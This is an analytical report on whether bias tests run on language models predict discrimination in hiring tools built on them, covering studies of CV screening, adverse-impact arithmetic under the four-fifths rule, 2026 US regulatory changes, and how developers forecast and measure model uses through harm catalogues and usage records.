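A developer can write a scenario for CV scoring much as a chemical supplier writes one for spraying a solvent, but the scenario helps the recruitment firm only if the developer's test results still hold inside the firm's product. Since about 2020, researchers have compared upstream tests, which they run on a model by itself, with downstream tests of an application built on it. Upstream tests that closely resemble the application can predict the direction of its bias fairly well, while general measures of bias predict very little. A developer is therefore more likely to foresee bias in a hiring product by testing a mock hiring tool than by relying on a single bias score.

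Bias here means that a model treats groups of people differently. None of these experiments ends with a court finding a violation, so even a perfect prediction of bias would not establish whether a model's use broke the law.

### Word associations and finished applications

The oldest of these tests measure bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The standard test, WEAT, checks, for example, whether male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. Many researchers assumed that reducing this bias would also reduce bias in the applications that use the embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, and knew of no earlier test.

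"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) reports experiments on whether WEAT, a test for bias in word embeddings, predicts bias in the applications that use them. The researchers made two kinds of embedding more or less biased, either by changing the text the embeddings learned from or by moving words around in them afterwards. They used each version to train an English program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and English and Spanish programs that detect hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT and the application's bias held in all conditions. In the pronoun task, the correlation was moderately positive with one kind of embedding and absent with the other. In English hate speech detection, one measure of bias rose with WEAT when the researchers had moved the words and fell with it when they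 had changed the text.

The pronoun task probably gave the clearest correlation because it used the same sort of career words as WEAT. Later work supports this. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when researchers used the same dataset for both. When they used a different dataset for the upstream measure, the correlation vanished, and the measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation downstream. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the opposite approach and ran WEAT with words from the downstream tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech, so matching the tests helps but isn't always enough.

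In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa, a language model much more complex than embeddings. They fine-tuned it to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, which is fairly close to reading CVs, and separately to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they changed the model's bias by adding random noise, running a debiasing algorithm, or skipping its original training. The bias of the finished classifiers barely changed. However strongly they applied the debiasing algorithm, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography said "he" as one whose biography said "she".

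Without any of these changes, upstream and downstream bias correlated moderately, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for comments. Steed and colleagues traced most of this correlation to the fine-tuning data, which contained much the same stereotypes as the text the model had originally learned from. A developer who saw only the correlation could easily mistake it for a successful prediction. For occupations, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% change in the ratio between the two recognition rates, while a large cut in upstream bias went with a change of 0.5%. The customer's data was therefore a far better predictor of downstream bias than the developer's model. But the customer had no easy remedy, because balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies made almost no difference.

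### When the customer only writes a prompt

The recruitment firm in the running example doesn't retrain the model, so the developer's tests are more likely to predict how it behaves in the firm's use. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting*, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The upstream test measured which occupation the model assigned the higher probability as a continuation. The downstream test posed the same choice as a multiple-choice question. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model picked it when the pronoun was male. The upstream and downstream figures correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

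This is close to the ideal case, since both tests used the same sentences and the same measure. The correlation also reflects only which occupations lean male or female, not how far they lean. For Llama 3 70B, the largest of the four, the average bias fell from about 22% to about 10% when the researchers asked a question. A developer relying on the upstream test would have known which occupations to warn about but would have overstated the bias more than twofold.

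Prediction gets worse when the downstream task is less like the test. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares three abstract tests of gender and occupation bias with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Among seven models, the one that seemed least biased on the abstract tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks only as often as expected by chance. Seven models is a small sample, but a recruitment firm that picks its model from a table of bias scores would be relying on the same sort of comparison.

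*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses tasks closer to hiring. It tests eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. In the upstream test, the models saw only a surname and divided 100 points among outcomes of different status, such as more or less prestigious universities. In the downstream test, they scored applicants for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid, whose profiles were identical except for the name. Each model answered 1,032 prompts.

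Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more points for high status than common ones, and six of the seven other models also showed a significant difference. But when the models scored applicants, five of the eight, including Gemini, scored the two groups within 0.1 standard deviations of each other, the margin Abdullah X had set in advance. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. Across the eight models, the correlation between associating surnames with status and favoring applicants who had them was 0.20. Eight models are too few to distinguish this from zero or to rule out a real relationship, but a comparison of 80 pairs of surnames within models gave an even weaker correlation of 0.07.

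These results should worry developers and their critics about equally, because an association test is poor evidence of how fairly the model will score applicants, whether it finds a strong stereotype or none.

### Anthropic's seventy decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by testing decisions directly. They all worked at Anthropic and tested its own model, Claude 2.0, on uses that its customers might never have tried.

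The researchers had a language model propose 96 topics for decisions about people and kept 70, including job offers, mortgages, parole and judging a figure skating competition. Each topic became a paragraph about a person that ended in a yes-or-no question, with "yes" always the better answer for that person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which gave 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts. In another version, they replaced the stated race and gender with names that suggested them. Human raters gave the questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

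For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability p that Claude would answer "yes", and converted it to log odds:

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The discrimination score is the difference in the log odds of a "yes" between a group and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0 means equal treatment, while a score of +1 means the group has a 73% chance of a "yes" when the baseline has a 50% chance. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were mostly smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Rewriting the questions in other styles, including one full of typos, changed the size of the effects but mostly not their direction.

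When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling Claude that discrimination was illegal, or that it must ignore demographic details, the average score fell sharply to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so Claude had not started giving everyone the same answer.

This is the clearest attempt so far by a developer to state risk conditionally. It specifies the task, the form of the input and the wording of the instruction, and reports how much the model's answer changes with the applicant's age, race or gender. Anthropic didn't permit automated decisions in the high-risk uses its researchers tested, but they could still list dozens of those uses and measure the model's behaviour without customer data. A developer that claims it can say nothing about uses it hasn't seen has to explain why it couldn't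 run similar tests.

Tamkin and colleagues' results don't directly measure the risk of a legal violation. The 70 decisions they tested fall under many different laws, and no discrimination law covers the one about whether to go on a date with somebody. A shift in probability also doesn't translate directly into rejected applicants. If a tool always takes the likelier answer, raising the probability of acceptance from 49% to 53% turns a rejection into an acceptance, but raising it from 90% to 91% changes nothing. The researchers also note that people may supply CVs or medical records instead of a paragraph, that a person may not follow the model's advice, and that small changes in a prompt could alter the results.

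### A company description and a 10% limit

Two years later, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed how much the details of a prompt can matter. Marks also works at Anthropic. Karvonen and Marks reused the 2023 scenarios and added a test with real information technology CVs, changing the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In this simple version, the models treated the groups almost equally. For the four open models, interview rates differed between groups by less than 2 percentage points.

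Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With the description of Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gap across these tests was 12 points.

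Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. US discrimination law also protects white applicants and men, so such a gap can still be unlawful. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference.

The employer would have trouble noticing this bias. In one scenario, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names might not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group, models favoured applicants from historically Black universities.

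Developers can foresee such effects, at least in part. Karvonen and Marks found them without access to any employer's hiring system, using public web pages and a few extra sentences, and a developer could do the same before release. But it couldn't infer from the simple test that its model is safe for hiring, even with a warning in the prompt. It could predict the direction of the bias, which was the same in every context, but not the size, which depended on combinations that the researchers found unpredictable. Their tests were also still simpler than real hiring, since most had no detailed job description.

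Identifying the patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralising them while the model ran, worked better than a warning. The gaps in the open models then stayed below 2.5 points and were typically below 1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The developer can use this method, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model, but a recruitment firm that uses an API can't because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

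A result can also go out of date with the next release. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications each for real entry-level jobs. The two applications in each pair differed only in the name, which suggested either a Black or a white applicant. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes to applications with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. A developer that had relied on its 2023 result would have warned customers about the wrong group. Because the test consists of short, automatic questions, it makes sense to repeat it for every release. But Gao and colleagues used a single plain instruction, so models that showed no gap might still show one with a more realistic prompt.

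In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Malt built test profiles from those of real freelancers. They found very little average discrimination against minority groups, but signs of ability counted for more in some groups than in others. A developer that publishes only the average gap would miss this difference.

### One model and three employers

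Even if a developer predicted a model's scores perfectly, it still couldn't say whether an employer would fail the four-fifths rule, the usual name for the 0.8 warning line, because that also depends on the cut-off. Suppose the scores of two groups of applicants each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread, and the means are 0.2 standard deviations apart. This is a small difference, and the two curves overlap by 92%. The adverse impact ratio is then

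ratio = [1 − Φ(c + 0.2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c)]

where c is the employer's cut-off, in standard deviations above the higher group's mean, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Three employers who use the same model with different cut-offs get these results:

| Cut-off (c) | Higher group selected | Lower group selected | Adverse impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
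| −0.84 | 80% | 73.9% | 0.92 | Passes |
| 0 | 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | Passes |
| 1.28 | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | Fails |

The ratio drops because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, so moving it slightly to the left removes a larger share of the people above a high cut-off than above a low one. With this gap, an employer fails if it selects less than about 36% of the higher group. Halving the gap to 0.1 standard deviations raises the ratio to 0.84 for the strictest employer in the table, but an employer that selects only 2.5% of the higher group would still fail, at 0.79. Popular employers with hundreds of applicants per post are therefore the most likely to fail, and they also have the most reason to buy screening software.

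The developer doesn't know the cut-off, but it can publish the whole table so that each employer can look up its own selection rate. Scores from 1 to 10 make this slightly harder, because moving the cut-off from 6 to 7 might reduce an employer's selection rate from half its applicants to a tenth, with nothing in between.

A more serious difficulty is that the 0.2 comes from a test that swaps names on identical CVs, which measures only how the model reacts to names. Real applicants also differ in education, previous employers and career gaps, so a model that ignores names completely can still give one group lower scores on average. The adverse impact ratio includes these differences. A developer can therefore measure part of the gap in advance, but the employer has to measure the whole gap on its own applicants.

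The employer may have too few applicants to be sure. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain, US guidance also looks for a difference that is statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be chance. With n applicants in each group, selection rates s₁ and s₂, and an average rate of s, the test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(s(1 − s) × 2/n)

and it must be at least 1.96 in size. Suppose that the 400 applicants in the running example split evenly into two groups, and that the employer selects 10% of one and 6.9% of the other. It advances about 20 people from one group and 14 from the other, and z is only about 1.1. It would need roughly 630 applicants from each group before the same rates became significant. A company that can combine the results of many employers could find a pattern much sooner than any of them could alone.

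Combining the results carelessly can also hide the pattern. Bommasani and colleagues found this in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. Its algorithms weren't language models, but the data are exceptional because they record real recommendations. They cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the ratio test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants failed both the ratio test and the significance test, even after a correction for multiple tests. The positions that failed had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

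Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built, and anyone who looked only at its overall ratio would have predicted no problem. The researchers applied the same cut-off to every position, so the different results must come from the models, which pymetrics trained separately for its clients, and from the people who applied. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, so the researchers think the true extent of adverse impact is probably larger. The 10.6% is about as close as any of these experiments comes to a rate of violation in real use, although it measures only warning signs.

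### The four-fifths rule in late 2026

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) calls the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb", so failing it doesn't settle a disparate impact case. Even if the employer justifies its selection method as necessary, the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory method would work as well. No bias test of the model can show whether CV scores predict good work in a given job.

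The rule's official status in the US is also in doubt. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has used for decades. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. The office thinks the law forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

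The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could continue to use the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal had gone to the White House for review. HR Dive describes an EEOC enforcement plan, with priorities through 2029, that includes a crackdown on disparate impact theories.

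The statute still applies despite these changes. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act itself contains provisions on disparate impact. The EEOC acknowledges that under the act's employment title it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so its guidelines could not have created disparate-impact liability, and withdrawing them can't abolish it. Applicants can still sue on their own, as Mobley did. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact, which seems wise.

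The dispute gives developers another reason to publish differences in scores and leave the legal threshold to the employer's lawyers. A developer that published a 10% chance of unlawful discrimination in May 2026 might have had to revise the figure in June, even if the model, the instruction and the cut-off stayed the same. The gap in scores and the table of selection rates would still be correct.

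### After fine-tuning

In all of these tests except Steed and colleagues', the customer uses the model without changing the parameters the developer tested. But a recruitment firm might fine-tune the model on thousands of old CVs and the employer's decisions about them. The model would then learn the employer's preferences, including any the employer would be embarrassed to write into an instruction. Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa, which is small by current standards, so their numbers may not apply to recent models. Their main finding probably still applies, because fine-tuning on past decisions directly trains the model whom to prefer.

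Some kinds of fine-tuning change much less. Sivakumar and colleagues compared models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The bias became somewhat smaller, but its pattern across occupations barely changed in the Mistral and Falcon models (correlation above 0.98). A developer therefore can't assume that general training in good behaviour has removed a model's underlying stereotypes, or that its test results will still hold after customers train the model further.

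Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, as Williams and colleagues warn. One such safeguard might be a trained refusal to rank applicants by ethnicity. The refusal depends on the same parameters that fine-tuning adjusts, not on a separate filter, so if every training example contains an answer, the model may learn to answer everything. Upstream tests that count a refusal as a safe result are therefore especially unreliable after fine-tuning. The developer may have recorded that its model refuses to pick the youngest candidate without finding out how it would choose if it complied.

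The developer can state that its figures apply only to the original model and publish the test so that customers can rerun it. If customers fine-tune on the developer's servers, the developer can automatically test every new version without reading the training data. For an open-weight model, it can release the test files with the parameters, but it cannot make anyone run the test.

### Benchmarks with a legal threshold

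A few recent tests also compare a model's behaviour with a threshold that regulators use. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Of 34 combinations of model, task and set-up, one had a ratio of selection rates below the four-fifths threshold. In that combination, which involved a hiring task, an agent running on a Sonnet model selected 50.0% of applicants with names that suggested white men and 64.6% of those with names that suggested Black women, a ratio of 0.774.

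The benchmark's creators call this ratio a "screening statistic" and not a finding about a deployed system. They used only 24 invented profiles, and the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error, so it easily gives a false alarm with so few. The ratio also depends on the selection rate. If the agent's scores followed bell curves like the ones above, the same gap would give a passing ratio of about 0.85 for an employer that selects 80% of the higher-scoring group, and a failing ratio of about 0.49 for one that selects 10%.

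*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) states the danger as a probability, as a conditional risk statement should. It reanalyses data from a 2024 experiment on résumé screening and calculates, for each scenario, the ratio of the lowest group selection rate to the highest. The ratio indicated harm in about 55% of scenarios (95% confidence interval 54.1% to 56.7%). The interval covers only chance variation between similar samples of scenarios. It does not account for how employers screen résumés in practice or how many do it this way, which remain unknown. Comparing the lowest of several groups with the highest also makes a finding of harm more likely than comparing two groups chosen in advance.

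These benchmarks and the pymetrics records show failures in 3% of the combinations that one team chose, 55% of the scenarios that another constructed, and 11% of the positions that real people applied for. It would be wrong to average these rates, or to ask which is right, because they cover different kinds of cases. A benchmark's failure rate predicts failures among employers only if its cases resemble what employers do, in roughly the same proportions.

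Within those limits, developers can use the scores to check whether a new version of a model does worse than the old one in the same set-up, whether a warning in the prompt helps, and which set-ups need a closer look. The scores should also predict some kinds of violation better than others. If a law requires that an applicant get a notice, a benchmark can check whether an agent sends it, and the result depends mostly on the agent and its instructions. Disparate impact should be harder to predict because it depends on who applies, how many people the employer selects and whether the selection method is justified, all of which a benchmark has to make up.

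A direct check would be to run a developer's mock hiring test on a model, wait until employers had used the same model for a year, and compare the predicted gaps with the real ones for each position. Tamkin and colleagues had only test results, and Bommasani and colleagues had only outcomes from real use. The developer can't measure the real gaps alone, because the employers hold the records of whom they rejected.

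## Forecasts of use compared with records of use

A developer can test a mock hiring tool before release only if somebody there has thought of hiring. Hiring is an obvious use, but people can use a general-purpose model for thousands of other things, some of which the developer may overlook. Researchers have built several tools that help people list uses and harms in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI have published statistics on what people do with their chatbots, so forecasts can be roughly compared with actual use. People had named most of the heavily regulated uses in those statistics years earlier, but the forecasts were much less accurate about how common each use or harm would become.

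### Finishing a sentence about harm

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, what could go wrong with five imaginary AI systems, including one that screened job applicants and one that judged loan applications. The researchers paired each person a system could affect, such as the applicant, the hiring manager or the applicant's family, with sixteen kinds of error. They turned each pair into a short scene that broke off mid-sentence. In a typical scene, the reader imagined being an applicant whom the system had wrongly found unqualified, and the text stopped at "you may be harmed because".

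The 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 endings, and the researchers rejected only 7% of them as nonsense or not really harmful. The endings about hiring mostly concerned lost opportunities or resources, but some described unfair treatment, legal repercussions and liability. The crowd workers wrote theirs in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. More than half of those who said how well they knew such systems were at most slightly familiar with them. If these workers could foresee that a hiring tool might treat applicants unfairly and get somebody into legal trouble, so could a developer's lawyers.

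However, the scenes already stated the use and the error, which are most of what a general-purpose developer has to think of. In pilot tests, some scenes did not say what would happen to the system's output, and the workers and GPT-3 invented bad uses for it. The researchers wanted consequences, not uses, so they made the wording more explicit. The discarded answers might have been more interesting to a general-purpose developer.

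The method also produced almost no information about frequency. When the researchers varied whether the system made an error once or repeatedly, the types of harm people named did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that their wording was too subtle, since in one scenario the only difference was between "a post" and "posts". A developer with this list would know to worry about unfair rejections but not how many to expect.

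Nine professionals who work on responsible AI, seven of them at one large technology company, reviewed the results and found harms and affected people they thought they would have missed. But they also noted that people using the tool have to read through all the harms instead of thinking them up.

### Lists that nobody scored against events

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people writing prompts for a new application. According to *RiskLens* (2026), the tool finds reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt, then generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. In the user study, 42 participants collected 895 different harms, some with the tool's help, and three raters scored each one for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. For one harm, an email tool leaking data from other users' messages, the raters scored the likelihood 3, 1 and 2,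 which illustrates how much reasonable people can disagree about an application that doesn't exist yet.

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the developer's problem, because its tool generates uses as well as classifying them under the EU's AI Act. In nine user studies on facial recognition, 25 practitioners rated the uses as realistic and 94.5% of the risk classifications as accurate. They had never come across many of the uses but thought that people would adopt them. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a longer list of uses, but it is weaker evidence of foresight. The 94.5% measures agreement with the participants, not with a court or with later events, and facial recognition has far fewer uses than a language model.

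*RiskRAG* (2025) draws on 450,000 model cards (documents that describe a model's uses and limits) and 600 real incidents to write a risk report organised by use. Fifty developers preferred its reports to standard model cards. In a later study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose models more carefully with its help. The incidents make the reports more concrete, but they can't also be used to test the forecast because it is based on them.

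*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams filled in impact assessment forms for one of two hypothetical systems, a general-purpose video chatbot or a version fine-tuned to interview job candidates. It concludes that such forms can help people imagine harms and reduce them. The teams with the interviewing chatbot had an advantage, because their instructions named the use that the other teams would have had to think of.

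A developer could score its own list of predicted uses against its later records. Suppose it lists 200 uses before release, and a year later its records show 120 common uses, 90 of which were on the list. The list included 75% of the common uses (90 of 120), and 45% of its predictions (90 of 200) turned out to be common uses. Both figures matter, because a list of every task in the economy would include nearly every use without helping anybody decide what to test. The user studies measured whether people found the lists realistic, useful or likely, but a list can have all these qualities and still score badly against the records.

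### Model cards and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison with real events. The researchers collected about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, as they stood in July 2024. Only 14% of the cards had a section about risks, and most of those sections contained only the site's template. The remaining sections mentioned risks 37,401 times. The researchers used a language model to sort these mentions and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database into seven categories.

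| Kind of risk or harm | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

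Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot. Academic researchers covered it better, and it made up 17% of the risks they listed. But they also wrote far more about social and economic harm than the incidents so far justify.

Developers had heard of malicious use, which accounts for about 1,500 mentions (4% of 37,401), so "blind spot" is a bit strong. The shares also partly reflect which text people copied most, because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. A better criticism is that the mentions of malicious use were too vague to use. One developer of a text-to-video model gave the risk as "outputs realistic faces". This describes what the model can do but names no victim or crime, and only hindsight makes it easy to read as a warning about deepfake fraud. Developers were often more specific about discrimination, and commonly mentioned hiring and health care.

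The recorded incidents are an imperfect check on forecasts. They cover all kinds of AI, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, which no developer of language models needed to foresee. They also come from media reports. A deepfake scam that takes thousands of dollars from people makes the news, but the applicant who scored 5 may not know there is anything to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the limitations of such data, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes underreporting of AI harms as systemic. The second paper still treats the databases as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. For discrimination in hiring, that bound is probably far below the true number.

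The database also includes alleged harms and near misses, so an entry doesn't establish that anybody broke a law. Nobody can calculate a rate of violation from the 869 incidents, because the number of uses they came from is unknown.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

Usage records supply the missing total amount of use, at least for a developer's own products. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Anthropic's Clio, describes how Clio sorts conversations. A language model first describes what the user wanted in each conversation, under instructions to leave out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and drops any group with too few users or too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example). Finally, a language model grades each remaining group's summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains something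 like a name.

*Clio* acknowledges that personal details could still get through if several of these safeguards fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic therefore audits the system regularly.

OpenAI likewise runs automated classifiers on messages after removing personal information, and its researchers don't see the raw text. According to the United Nations University, researchers on the company's 2025 study could run only queries approved in advance, and got results only for groups of at least 100 users.

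These protections limit what a developer can learn about legal risks from Clio, which was designed to identify classes of use and provides little beyond that. In a sample of a million conversations, a minimum group size of 50 hides any use that makes up less than 0.005% of the total, even an illegal one. If a group meets the minimum, the developer can learn that people score CVs with its model, but not who the employer is or which applicants lost out.

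Clio builds its groups from the conversations it analyzes, so it can find uses that nobody had thought of, while a classifier with a fixed list can only sort conversations into categories chosen in advance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows the difference using 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When the researchers derived topics from the text, they found distinct local uses for health, religion, translation and earning money online that a fixed list had placed in generic categories.

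### Health, money, law and hiring in the records

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. It found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them, and that non-work use had grown from 53% to more than 70%. TechSpot reports that practical guidance made up 28.8%, and that this category includes tutoring, how-to advice, health, fitness, beauty and creative ideas. A question about chest pain and a request for help with fractions therefore both count as practical guidance.

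OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular release. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that writing fell by that amount over the period and that practical advice now leads with 28.1% of requests. A second article, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, adds that decisions are now the leading work use in the United States. This category is too broad to show how often people use ChatGPT for the kinds of decisions Colorado's law covers, since a decision at work can be about whom to hire or which printer to buy.

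The same release sorts work use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) gives preparing teaching materials, developing marketing content and analysing business data as examples. These standard categories of work will be very useful to labour economists, but a lawyer needs to know what happens to the person described in the data, and "analysing business data" may or may not include ranking 400 applicants.

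Anthropic's records differ because its users are different. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a sample from February 2026, in which computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's own site and personal use 42%. In June, Anthropic reported that the personal share of conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turn to medical questions, emotional support and investment advice. Tax questions rose before the US filing deadline to eight times the level of an average day in May, an increase developers could have predicted without a usage report.

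Job applications also appear in the June report, but discrimination law regulates the employer's side of hiring, and an applicant's use of a model is usually lawful. Anthropic also cautions that it can't conclusively tell what jobs its users have. A question about drug doses may come from a nurse or a patient, and the law may treat answers to the two quite differently.

The headline figures show that people use chatbots for health, tax and investment questions, but they don't give a clear share for health, law, finance or hiring. The categories describe topics and tasks, while whether a law applies usually depends on who acts on the answer and what happens to whom. P(use), the first factor in the formula for violation risk, is therefore hard to estimate from public data. Developers could estimate it better from the conversations they hold.

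### One more question for the classifier

Anthropic (2026) said in January that it produces many of its measures by having Claude answer specific questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation is for work, education or personal purposes. The company could add a question about whether the user is choosing whom to hire, lend to or house. This would require few changes to the existing system, but estimating how often rare uses occur would require careful calculation.

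Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 really does screen job applicants. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It then flags about 1.09% of conversations, nearly eleven times the true share, and only one flag in twelve is right. If the developer knows the error rates from a hand-checked sample, it can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

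With these numbers the result is (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the developer believes its false alarm rate is 0.9% when it's really 1%, the estimate doubles to about 0.2%. A developer can therefore count a common regulated use, such as asking for health advice, fairly well, but it can count a rare one well only if it has measured the classifier's error rates very precisely.

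With the same numbers, eleven out of twelve flagged conversations would have nothing to do with hiring, so a flag alone is poor evidence about any one customer. Somebody would have to read the text to find out which ones were about hiring, and business contracts often restrict that.

### Traffic outside the published counts

The published figures leave out some business use. OpenAI's figures exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, its programming tool, and the company says they probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Anthropic's figures include API traffic only if customers send it directly to Anthropic, so they exclude a recruitment firm that uses Claude through a cloud company. These gaps matter because an employer with 400 applications to screen is more likely to buy a business product than to paste CVs into a personal account.

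A developer may still know about a use that doesn't appear in a published report. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's enterprise privacy policy that allows the company to run any business data through automated classifiers, partly "to better understand how our services are used". OpenAI may keep the resulting labels, which don't contain the data itself. In principle, it could count how often its business customers screen applicants without keeping or reading any CVs, though it may not have a category for that use.

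For open-weight models, the closest thing to a usage record is a family tree showing which models were made from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in this way. The developer of a base model can use such a map to find the model's descendants, and may discover a class of use, such as CV screening, from a descendant's name or description. But the map contains only what people upload, so it misses models that firms fine-tune and keep on their own servers, and it misses everyone who runs the original unchanged. It also does little to distinguish a descendant with no real users from one that is constantly used to screen job applicants.

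Rao and colleagues suspect that the documentation for many derived models simply repeats the risk section of the model they came from. If so, the documentation for a screening tool can contain a warning written for an earlier model, before anyone had considered using it for screening.

### What came as a surprise

Developers could have foreseen that their models would be used in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. Crowd workers in AHA! had considered all three uses by August 2022, Anthropic researchers tested model decisions about job offers and mortgages in 2023, and model cards from before August 2024 warn against relying on models for legal advice or critical medical decisions. Tax and investment questions are such ordinary uses of an assistant that a developer would find it hard to justify not foreseeing them.

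Whether developers could have foreseen fraud is less clear. Developers and researchers had both named it, but developers gave it a small share of their attention, and malicious use is now nearly as common as discrimination in the incident database. A developer could honestly say that it underestimated the scale of fraud, but not that the idea had never come up.

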